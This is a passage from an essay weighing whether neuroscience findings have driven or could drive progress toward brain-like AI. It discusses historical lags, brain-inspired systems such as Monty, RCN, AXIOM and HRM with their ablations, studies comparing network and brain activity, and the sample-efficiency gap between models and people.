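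Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Hassabis and colleagues use "neuroscience" broadly enough to include psychology. On that definition, temporal-difference learning is a fair example, because it developed alongside studies of animal behaviour. But the bottleneck dispute is about the value of brain maps and neural recordings, and psychology experiments provide little evidence about that. If only work that measured neurons or synapses counts, the main cases left are convolutional networks, elastic weight consolidation and the loose idea of a neural network.

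The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt publicised in 1958, adjusted its connections as it learned. Quanta Magazine traces this idea to Hebb's 1949 proposal about the brain, and deep learning still trains networks by changing connection strengths. Gershman leaves the perceptron aside to look for more specific contributions, so his essay somewhat understates how much machine learning has taken from neuroscience. However, the general idea has been available for more than seventy years, and using it doesn't require more measurements of the brain.

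The people making these arguments also have different interests. "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" came from four researchers at DeepMind, which had presented neuroscience as part of its approach, and Zador and colleagues were asking for funding. Gershman is a computational neuroscientist, so he had little to gain from playing down his own field. But LeCun, one of Zador's co-authors, knows better than most people what influenced the networks he built in 1989. His support is good evidence that Hubel and Wiesel's work mattered to him, though it doesn't show that convolutional networks depended on it.

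Both sides mostly agree that neuroscience's influence on machine learning has declined. Zador and colleagues say that much machine-learning research now builds on older methods, which drew on decades-old neuroscience, and that only a minority of researchers use newer findings. They regard this as a missed opportunity, while sceptics see it as a sign that new findings are less useful, because scaling up simple systems has worked much better than most people expected. Progress since 2022 fits the sceptics' explanation better, since much of it has come from larger and better-trained transformers. But the decline is weak evidence about how useful new kinds of brain measurement would be.

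In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the machine-learning researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou says that turning neuroscience findings directly into algorithms is often very difficult and the benefit is often marginal. He thinks neuroscience is most useful for suggesting what to attempt, and that engineers then need mathematics to work out how to do it.

Hassabis and Gershman both think neuroscience can also help check ideas that engineers already have. If an algorithm performs poorly but neuroscientists find something like it in the brain, engineers have a reason to keep working on it. DeepMind's use of replay may be an example. Such checks could save years of work on the wrong ideas, but they would hardly show up in a list of inventions and their dates.

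### How far to trust the dates

| Case and starting point | Finding to first algorithm | First algorithm to working system | Finding to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, from cat visual cortex (1962) | 18 years (1980) | 9 years (1989) | 50 years (2012) |
| Temporal-difference learning, from a theory of conditioning (1972) | 16 years (1988) | 7 years (backgammon, 1995) | 41 years (Atari, 2013) |
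| Temporal-difference learning, from the dopamine match (1997) | −9 years | 7 years | 16 years |
| Experience replay, from recordings in rats (1994) | −2 years (1992) | 21 years (Atari, 2013) | 19 years |
| Elastic weight consolidation, from imaging of mouse synapses (2009) | 8 years (2017) | Less than a year | Not yet |

A negative number means the algorithm came first. The 1972 theory is Rescorla and Wagner's proposal that animals learn from the difference between the reward they expect and the reward they get. The table leaves out rectified linear units and transformers because neither can be clearly traced to a single brain experiment.

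The exact lags depend on debatable choices. Hassabis and colleagues trace convolutional networks to Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper, *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, which would make every lag measured from the finding three years longer. If Fukushima's 1975 network counts as the first algorithm, the lag from the 1962 paper falls from 18 years to 13. The date when reinforcement learning came into wide use is also debatable, because engineers had used it before the Atari system made it famous. None of these choices changes the order of events in the vision case, and computing power and data would still account for 23 years of the lag in that case.

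Survivorship bias is a bigger problem. People remember Hubel and Wiesel's findings partly because convolutional networks succeeded. Thousands of other findings never led to a useful algorithm, so they have no lag to measure. Relying on the successful cases would therefore exaggerate how likely a new brain map is to help AI, even if their average lag were accurate for the maps that do help.

Citations can mislead too, because researchers often notice a similarity to the brain after they have built something. Hassabis and colleagues say the randomness of real neurons motivated dropout, a method that switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. But in a fuller 2014 account of dropout, Hinton and his co-workers said they were motivated by a theory about the role of sexual reproduction in evolution. Counting how often AI papers cite neuroscience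 would therefore be a poor measure of influence. It would include the 1997 dopamine paper as a source of reinforcement learning and miss an engineer who learned about the visual cortex from a textbook.

### Would earlier discoveries have sped up AI?

If Hubel and Wiesel had published in 1952 instead of 1962, Fukushima or somebody else might have built a neocognitron earlier, although the computers of the time would have made it harder. But AlexNet would still have needed backpropagation, fast graphics chips and a large collection of labelled photographs, so it would probably still have arrived in about 2012. Earlier discovery would have lengthened the lag between the finding and its use without bringing useful image recognition much closer. Neuroscience wasn't the bottleneck in this case, even if it contributed something essential.

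Temporal-difference learning supports the theory-first view more directly. Sutton and Barto already had the relevant experimental results but spent years finding the right way to describe the problem. Gershman argues more generally that researchers can't find a principle in brain data unless they first know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists have often borrowed that knowledge from other fields, including information theory and statistical mechanics. Jonas and Kording ran into the same problem in their microprocessor study.

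This history is an uncertain guide to brain-like AGI because hardware caused much of the delay in the vision case, and that delay is now much shorter. Fukushima's successors waited decades for enough computing power, but a laboratory that learned how the cortex assigns credit could test the idea on a large network almost immediately. The lag from finding to wide use might be a few years instead of fifty. With less waiting for hardware, discovery and interpretation would make up a larger share of the total time, so either could become the bottleneck even though neither held back AlexNet.

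The other reason is that these cases all begin with an existing finding or algorithm. They can't include an algorithm that engineers have failed to invent because nobody has made the measurement they needed. Marblestone couldn't explain how the brain learns from little data, and the algorithm behind that ability could be an example. Engineers have plenty of hardware for trying to reproduce the ability, but explaining it may take a new measurement, though someone might instead work it out from old papers, as Sutton did with conditioning.

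## Attempts to build AI from what neuroscience already knows

If the published literature is enough to work out the brain's learning algorithm, people who build AI from that literature should be making progress. Several groups have tried, one for about twenty years. Some of their systems learn from far fewer examples than ordinary deep learning needs, but none works outside a narrow area. How much this counts against the theory-first view depends on whether a small, early version of the correct algorithm would look impressive.

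### Hawkins and the cortical column

Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to reverse-engineer the cortex and build software on the same principles. Byrnes writes in *Two subsystems* that Hawkins's work helped lead him to his own picture of the brain. Hawkins now proposes that each cortical column, a small vertical unit repeated across the cortex, learns models of whole objects, and that columns reach a shared answer by something like voting.

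The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, has turned this theory into an open-source system called Monty. It works roughly like this:

1. A sensor examines a small patch of an object and passes on what it finds there, such as a curved surface, together with the location.
2. A "learning module", which plays the part of a column, stores that feature at that location in a coordinate system attached to the object.
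3. To recognise an object later, the module keeps a list of possible objects and orientations. After each movement of the sensor, it lowers the ranking of those that predicted the wrong feature.
4. If there are several modules, they share their leading candidates, which speeds up recognition.

A curved surface could belong to a mug or a bowl, for instance, but if the sensor moves sideways and reaches a handle, the bowl becomes less likely.

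In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Monty's developers tested how well it recognises household objects and identifies their orientation. Learning changes only what Monty has stored about the current object at the current location. Learning about a bowl therefore can't overwrite what it has stored about a mug, which can happen in an ordinary network. The developers also found that Monty compares favourably with deep learning in the computation it needs.

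This is a real advantage, but Monty's programmers give it three-dimensional coordinates directly, while a cortex has to work out locations from the activity of neurons. How it does so is one of the things an engineer would want to know. The developers also left unsupervised learning (learning without labels) for later, although they designed Monty around it. According to *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the same kind of module should eventually model things using any sense and at any level of abstraction. Recognising a mug is a long way from that, and Monty's developers describe it as a simple, first-generation implementation.

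### Letters from a few examples

Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left to co-found Vicarious in 2010. In 2017 he and his colleagues published the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) in *Science*. They based it on existing findings about the visual cortex, such as the sideways connections between neurons that detect edges, and the feedback that helps separate an object from its background.

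RCN models how letters produce images. It represents a letter's outline separately from its surface, and builds the outline from smaller pieces of contour that can shift a little as long as they still join up. To read an image, it first finds likely letters from the edges, then works back down from each letter to check which edges that letter would explain. If an "m" explains all the edges in a region, RCN can reject the "r" and "n" that it also found there.

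George and his colleagues tested RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs. Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve it 1% of the time, and RCN solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs. It also read text in photographs more accurately than a deep network trained on about 300 times as much data.

The team also compared RCN with a convolutional network that they trained on 2.3 million CAPTCHA images. That network read 89.9% of the words correctly, but its accuracy fell to 38.4% when the letters were 15% further apart and to 7% when they were 25% further apart. People barely notice such a change. The network had apparently learned the spacing along with the letters, while RCN, which models each letter as an object, didn't have this problem.

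RCN is probably the best evidence in this group for the theory-first view. Its designers greatly improved data efficiency using old findings, without a new brain map. But much of the gain came from structure that people designed for recognising shapes, so it doesn't show that anyone had found a learning procedure that would also work for planning or language. Deep learning went on to dominate computer vision. Vicarious moved into industrial robots, and Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022.

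### Learning games by active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as parts of one process. An agent models how the world produces its sensations, and chooses actions it expects to bring preferred outcomes or reduce its uncertainty. Friston and colleagues at the company VERSES built a game-playing system called AXIOM on this theory and described it in a 2025 paper led by Conor Heins.

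AXIOM, which doesn't use backpropagation, divides each frame of a game into objects and describes their movements with a set of simple rules. A ball might follow one rule while it travels in a straight line and another when it hits a paddle. When none of the existing rules explains what happens, AXIOM adds a new one, sometimes after a single event. From time to time it also merges redundant rules.

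AXIOM learned to play a set of simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps each, or minutes of play, and generally did at least as well as two strong deep-learning systems given the same experience. However, its developers designed the games, which suit its built-in assumption that the world consists of distinct objects that mostly move in simple ways. Human infants seem to have similar expectations, so the assumption is reasonable to build in. But much of AXIOM's learning speed may come from this assumption rather than from active inference. An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs, would help separate the two effects.

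### A brain-inspired design put to the test

Researchers did run such ablations on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that higher areas of the cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones. They built a network with a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast module, meant for details:

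1. The fast module updates several times while the slow module stays fixed.
2. The slow module updates once, using the result. This gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After a few of these cycles, the network produces an answer and either stops or feeds its internal state back in for another pass.

The two speeds in HRM address the known tendency of recurrent networks to settle into a stable state, after which further steps change almost nothing. Each slow update disturbs the fast module so that it starts computing again. Wang and colleagues also sent the error back only through the last step of each module, which avoids storing the network's whole history for backpropagation. They consider this closer to what a brain could do.

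HRM has only 27 million parameters. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5%. (Large language models have since overtaken both by a wide margin.)

They also claimed nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, but this claim seems to mix up two experiments. The near-perfect result appears to come from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports 54.5% accuracy for the original HRM when trained on the smaller set. This is still impressive for a network of its size, since an ordinary transformer trained on the same 1,000 puzzles solved essentially none.

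The non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests then examined the model. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers considered the drop from about 41% to 32% larger than usual but not a sign of serious overfitting. They then changed one part of HRM at a time:

| Change | Result on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
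|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the tasks used in the test, leaving out 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Train on 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

So the two-speed hierarchy, which had attracted most of the attention, explained little of the score. The 5-point gap may overstate its contribution, because HRM used more computation than the transformer that replaced it. Repeated refinement mattered far more, especially during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both used only one pass to answer.

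Later work supports this conclusion. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters. The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence.

An engineer could have arrived at HRM's refinement loop without reading any neuroscience, because it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine-learning design, as ARC Prize points out. Defenders of brain-inspired design could reply that recurrence comes from the brain too. Wang and colleagues did list recurrent connections among the principles they borrowed, and they compared their repeated training passes to the brain's rhythms.

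HRM also resembled the brain in a way that could easily have misled people. Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions each module's activity spreads across, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of variances)² ÷ (sum of squared variances)

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a network's activity uses. It is 3 when three dimensions each have a variance of 1, and 1 when their variances are 3, 0 and 0. After the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was trained on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 in its slow module and 30 in its fast one. In an untrained copy, it was about 41 in both. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also use more dimensions than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with about 3 in the trained HRM. Wang and colleagues thought their model had learned a fundamental principle of organisation, though they admitted that the evidence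 was only correlational. Ablations on different puzzles suggest that a network can have this brain-like feature even if the feature contributes little to its performance.

HRM is only a weak test of the theory-first view, because its design is based on a very general idea about the cortex and both its modules are built from ordinary transformer parts. It also isn't a general learner. It has to train on a task's worked examples before attempting that task, and it identifies each task by a code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. But it shows why a good score from a brain-inspired system is poor evidence for the neuroscience behind it until someone removes the brain-inspired part and measures how much the score changes.

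### Simulating the tissue

Henry Markram wanted to assemble detailed measurements into a simulation and see what it did, rather than guess the cortex's algorithm. He launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

The project's researchers measured the shapes and electrical properties of neurons from young rats, then filled a virtual block of tissue with copies. They had no wiring map, so they used software to predict the synapses from where the simulated branches came close together and from the available experimental statistics. In 2015 they published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex. A later version had 4.2 million, about one for every 20,000 neurons in a human brain.

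Markram also led the bid for the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that began in 2013 and cost about €600 million. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management, and Markram lost control of the project the following year. When it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, shared software and computers with brain-inspired chips, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain had not produced one either when it closed at the end of 2024.

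Both projects aimed mainly to help neuroscience and medicine, so it would be unfair to judge them as failed attempts at AGI. They are more useful as evidence about what kind of detail matters. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Seung, who later used fly wiring to predict what cells do, compares Blue Brain's model neurons with the simpler "weighted voting" model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and fires if the total is high enough. Blue Brain's neurons are far more realistic, but Seung thinks the simple model approximates many neurons well, although it fails badly for some.

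The fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues succeeded with simple neurons because it had real wiring and a task to learn. Blue Brain's 2015 model had elaborate neurons but neither real wiring nor a task. Its failure to produce anything intelligent is therefore a good argument against simulating first and hoping the function will become clear. It is a much weaker argument against Marblestone's plan to use real wiring to choose between existing algorithms.

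### What weak prototypes show

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes from this line of work that the cortex's algorithm is still undiscovered. Neuroscientists have published dozens of theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do, but the theories contradict one another, and the simulations that support some of them are "unimpressive toy models". If one of these theories were correct and complete, he argues, somebody could turn it into a program that does everything a cortex does, including running a company, but nobody has written such a program.

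A reader objected in the comments that the first step doesn't follow. A human brain can't do science until it has had many years of upbringing, much of it from adults who correct its mistakes. Children learn by copying the people around them and from books, and the commenter knew of no brilliant person who grew up without human contact. So a program running the right algorithm might look feeble because it lacks a body, a childhood and other people to learn from.

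Byrnes conceded part of this. He reworded his post to say that a correct theory *could* be turned into such a program, since the programmer would also need a suitable training environment, good settings and code without bugs. But he doesn't think the environment would be hard to provide. He guesses that simulated blocks to play with and free access to the internet, especially YouTube, would be enough. He pointed out that curious people teach themselves to expert level without anyone making them do homework, and that deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language without exposure to a grammatical one. He also said that existing models of the cortex are so basic that even their creators consider them incomplete.

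The last point is his best, because the people who built these models already say that something is missing, so he doesn't need to infer it from poor performance. The Nicaraguan case helps him less. Those children developed the language after schools brought them together. Before that, deaf children growing up apart mostly used gestures they had worked out with their families. This is evidence that the right learning algorithm can do without teachers, but it also suggests that the algorithm may need other learners.

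Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, perhaps in a couple of weeks after some work on efficiency. If he's right, every group described here could have afforded the necessary hardware, so a lack of computing power wouldn't explain a weak prototype. It still could if the brain does much more computation than he thinks.

Even if Byrnes's inference is sound, it shows only that nobody has published a complete algorithm, and Marblestone would readily accept that. It doesn't show whether the missing piece is an idea or a measurement. Another commenter, who had worked for a long time in a laboratory that builds detailed models of the cortex, thought the measurements were at least partly to blame. In that commenter's experience, the available data and the methods for combining them didn't constrain the models enough, and modellers could change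 unspecified details from one small test to the next. This is one person's recollection, but it fits what we would expect if the data-first view were right.

The weakness of today's brain-like systems also doesn't show that success is far off. Byrnes expects such a system to seem irrelevant until very late in its development. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, whereas a system that learns from scratch has to build up its understanding first, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing itself. It would also get little attention until it could do something that language models can't. Byrnes thinks that by then it would be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away from superintelligence. He may be right, but this makes the theory-first view hard to test, because decades of unimpressive prototypes would fit his view whether the answer was two years away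 or fifty.

### An experiment that could tell the difference

The objection about upbringing is much weaker for animals. A young mouse learns to find its way around and look for food within weeks, without books or school. If all mammals' cortices run similar algorithms, a mouse-sized network running a correct one should learn comparable skills. Researchers could test a candidate algorithm by giving it roughly the experience a young animal gets and comparing it with that animal rather than with an adult human.

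Researchers would need two controls: the same system with its brain-inspired part replaced, as in the HRM ablations, and an ordinary network of the same size. They should also train each system with increasing amounts of experience. Suppose (with invented scores) that one candidate gets 20, 35 and 50 points after one, ten and a hundred weeks of experience, while another gets 20, 22 and 22. The first may just need more experience. The second is probably missing something, unless its settings are bad, so the researchers would have to try a reasonable range of settings before giving up on it.

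Part of this experiment already exists for vision. Justin Wood raised newly hatched chicks in enclosures where the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen, and the chicks could later recognise it from unfamiliar angles. The experimenters controlled nearly everything the chicks saw, so they could recreate it for a machine. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained transformers on simulated views from inside such an enclosure, and the transformers also learned to recognise the object.

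That result means that failure on this task can't be blamed on the training environment, but it also shows that the task is too easy to distinguish a brain-like algorithm from an ordinary one. A better test would use a skill that young animals learn from limited experience but standard networks fail to learn from the same experience. Choosing what to look at is a possible example, though a correct copy of the cortex's algorithm might fail at it without the curiosity drive that Byrnes thinks it needs. Experimenters would therefore have to try several sets of drives before blaming the algorithm.

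## Whether machine learning reaches brain-like solutions on its own

Engineers designed transformers for translation, but the transformers that learned from a chick's view of the world matched the chicks. People who expect machine learning to reach the brain's algorithms without neuroscience think such matches will be common, because brains and engineers face the same problems and those problems have few good solutions.

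A network could resemble a brain in its architecture, its learning rule or its representations, which are the patterns of activity that encode a picture or a sentence after training. Resemblance in one does not guarantee resemblance in the others. In the first section's toy network, for example, two different learning rules both ended at a weight of 3. Yet most published comparisons measure only representations. Aran Nayebi, who led the study of hidden learning rules, told the podcaster Paul Middlebrooks in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (2025) that researchers could have tried to match dendrites or neurotransmitters instead. He said they match the activity of populations of neurons because this has worked, although no theory implies that it must.

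### Predicting a neuron from a network

The usual comparison has four steps:

1. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and to a trained network, and record the activity of both.
2. For each neuron, they find the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces its responses to most of the pictures.
3. They use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the pictures they held back.
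4. They divide the correlation between predicted and real responses by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows.

Suppose the best sum is 3 × unit A + 1 × unit B. If a held-back picture gives A an activity of 2 and B an activity of 1, the sum predicts a response of 7. If these predictions correlate 0.4 with the real responses, and noise would limit even a perfect model to 0.8, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Testing on held-back pictures is essential because a sum of thousands of units can fit almost any responses used to choose its weights.

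Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, applied this method to monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of vision where many neurons respond to whole objects, and V4, an intermediate stage. Among many candidate networks, the ones that categorised objects more accurately also predicted IT better. The team then tested a network that matched people on a range of recognition tasks. Its last layer predicted IT and its middle layers predicted V4, although nobody had trained it on brain data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that networks trained to recognise objects even predicted the neurons' responses better than networks trained to imitate them. Other studies have found the same ordering of layers, including *Inconsistencies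 between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*.

Vision is a poor test of whether machine learning reaches brain-like solutions on its own, though, because the design of convolutional networks was partly based on Hubel and Wiesel's work. Language is a fairer test, since neuroscience had little influence on the design of transformers. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. Models that were better at predicting the next word were generally better at predicting brain activity too. After allowing for noise in the recordings, the best transformers accounted for nearly all the variation in responses to sentences.

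Schrimpf and colleagues also found that architecture contributed substantially to the match. Some networks with random weights did fairly well, so here too part of the match came from architecture rather than learning. Later work has also weakened the evidence linking the match to a model's ability. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study by Hosseini and colleagues in which models came close to their best match after 100 million words of training, and further gains in prediction didn't improve the match.

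### The match stopped improving

If good solutions are scarce, better networks should keep getting more brain-like. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, the match to monkey IT rose with accuracy only until networks classified about 70% of ImageNet images correctly. At that point, the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Linsley and his co-authors found that networks with higher accuracy matched IT less well. His group had made the same claim in an earlier paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023).

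Linsley and colleagues checked this against a second set of monkey recordings, using hundreds of networks from one software library, 111 of which had reached human-level accuracy. One network from 2023 that outperformed people matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. The team also had people highlight the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other things, such as background textures and labels.

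Those networks differed in many ways at once, including their training data. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) avoided much of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by training over 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. The match to neurons levelled off instead of falling, and their fitted curve has a ceiling of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect.

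The networks' mistakes, however, kept becoming more like those of primates, and the curve for behaviour approaches a perfect score, though extremely slowly. The remaining mismatch is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.06, so halving it takes about 100,000 times as much computing. A network can therefore behave more and more like a primate while its internal activity gets no closer to a primate's.

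*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) did not find a plateau. More accurate vision models were more like one another and more like the human visual cortex. That comparison used brain scans, which combine the activity of very many neurons, whereas the monkey studies used electrodes. The results may disagree because networks converge on the coarse pattern that scans detect but differ in finer detail, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

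A network's training objective may matter more to how well it matches the brain than its accuracy at naming objects. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that networks that learn from video without labels match human visual cortex best. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* reports a similar result for mice, with a recurrent network trained to predict what it will see next matching most closely among the models compared. These results lend some support to the reinvention argument, since engineers have their own reasons to train networks on unlabelled video, and Byrnes thinks the cortex does prediction.

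Linsley and his co-authors don't think deep learning is the wrong framework either. When they trained networks to use the features people had highlighted, the match to IT improved significantly. But the improvement came from human data, which engineers won't need if the reinvention argument is right.

### What a high score proves

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short video clips. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models scored highest overall, followed closely by CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and a network that learns to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. On the weighted-sum method, the best models predicted activity in a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's visual cortex did.

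I think this is better read as a sign that the test is too easy than as evidence of convergence, because networks with different architectures, data and objectives can't all work the way the cortex does.

Höfling and her co-authors therefore added a harder test. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex (V1) predicts some areas of another person's brain well and others badly, and this profile is similar from person to person. A good model of V1 should have the same profile, so it shouldn't predict later areas as well as it predicts V1. No model matched the brains as closely as they matched each other, and the V-JEPA models failed the stricter test for most areas.

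Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found that a single prediction score can hide differences between networks. They split the brain's responses to photographs into components and kept those that recurred when a person saw the same photograph again. In some cases, a trained network and an untrained copy predicted the responses about equally well overall but captured different components.

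Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). In ordinary photographs, features such as a cat's outline and its fur appear together, so a network that responds to fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to outlines. To find out which feature matters, experimenters have to separate them, for instance by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. People usually call that picture a cat, while many standard networks have classified it by the skin. Bowers and his colleagues want models judged by controlled experiments like this.

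Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of one network is a reason to build another. This seems right to me as a defence of using networks in neuroscience. But it does little to support the reinvention argument, which concerns the networks that engineers build for their own purposes, and those networks keep failing such tests.

### Grid cells that depend on the training target

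Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of points arranged in a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks trained to track their position developed similar units. It looked as if training on this task was enough to make networks arrive at the brain's solution.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) then trained thousands of such networks while varying the details. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended heavily on what the network was trained to output. Networks trained to output plain coordinates didn't develop them, while some trained to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells did, if those cells' response curves had a particular shape and width.

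Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had produced some of the earlier results, answered that their theory already explained which targets and constraints lead to grids, so the successful choices weren't arbitrary. Both sides can be right, but if grids appear only when researchers supply a suitable training target, training on navigation alone isn't enough. The idea of using place cells as a target came from neuroscience.

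### Two ideas that engineers had first

Matching activity is indirect evidence about algorithms. In a couple of cases, researchers have compared the algorithms themselves.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind had a program learn the whole range of possible rewards and their probabilities, which improved its play on Atari games. This is distributional reinforcement learning. In the version most relevant to the brain, many predictors learn side by side, and each has two learning rates:

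change in prediction = a × error, if the reward is better than predicted

change in prediction = b × error, if it is worse

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor with a = b settles at 5. If a is three times b, the predictor settles at 7.5, because a shortfall of 7.5 has the same effect as a gain of 2.5. If b is three times a, it settles at 2.5. When the reward is always exactly 5, all three settle at 5. The spread among the predictors therefore carries information about risk that a single average would lose.

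The theory predicts that a reward of 6 should produce a positive error in the predictors at 2.5 and 5, and a negative one in the predictor at 7.5. Dabney and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that received rewards of varying size. Some neurons fired more than usual in response to rewards that made others fire less. The neurons that needed a larger reward to increase their firing also tended to react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the two learning rates require. The researchers could also roughly reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity.

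This result is better evidence for reinvention than any brain score, because it concerns how a system learns and because the engineers had the idea first. However, they were refining temporal-difference learning, which had developed alongside research on animals, so their work wasn't fully independent of that research. The result is also limited to predictions of reward and doesn't address how the cortex assigns credit among its own connections.

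The other case concerns memory. James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens (2022) showed that transformers are closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus, in which an animal stores what it sees together with where it is. Write each location as a list of numbers k and each sight as a list v. Hebbian learning stores the pair by adding vkᵀ to a table of weights. If the animal later returns to a location q, the table gives back:

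sum over all memories of v × (k · q)

Here k · q measures how similar a stored location is to the present one, so the output is a blend of past sights, weighted towards the nearest places. Attention in a transformer computes almost the same thing. It compares a query with a set of keys and returns a blend of the corresponding values, but it first applies a function called softmax to the similarities, which exaggerates their differences and turns them into weights that add up to 1.

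For example, suppose an animal has stored cheese at location (1, 0) and water at (0, 1), and is now at (0.9, 0.1). The Hebbian memory returns 0.9 parts cheese and 0.1 parts water. Softmax returns 99.97% cheese if the similarities are first multiplied by 10.

The correspondence needed one change to the transformer. A standard transformer labels each item by its position in a sequence. Whittington and his colleagues used labels that update with each movement, so that a step north followed by a step south restores the original label. With this change, the network developed units that resembled grid cells and place cells.

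So engineers had unintentionally converged on an architecture close to a hippocampal memory. But the mathematics links transformers to a model of the hippocampus, and that model may be wrong. The researchers also trained their network with backpropagation, so its similarity to the hippocampus isn't evidence of how the hippocampus acquires its location codes.

### How much experience learning takes

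If engineers already had an equivalent of the brain's learning algorithm, their systems should need about as much experience as people do. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that current systems need vastly more. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A training set of 10 to 100 trillion tokens is 50,000 to 500,000 times as large as the person's total.

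*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post from June 2026, argues that most of the gap in sample efficiency between deep learning and people comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent well over a decade learning about objects and motion. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under 2 minutes, but took over 20 minutes when the experimenters disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects. Children also learn from more than words, and the post estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a leading text collection contains.

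Patel replies to that last point that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes human learning efficient. Byrnes made the same argument in the comments on the post. I find it persuasive against explanations that rely on the volume of visual data, though blind children still learn a great deal by touch and movement.

Another proposed explanation is size, since larger networks need fewer examples and the brain has more synapses than any current model has parameters. Here it is possible to do the sum. A widely used formula for language models is:

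loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. When engineers divide a computing budget optimally between N and D, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the loss. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Even an infinite network of the current kind would therefore leave most of a 50,000-fold gap.

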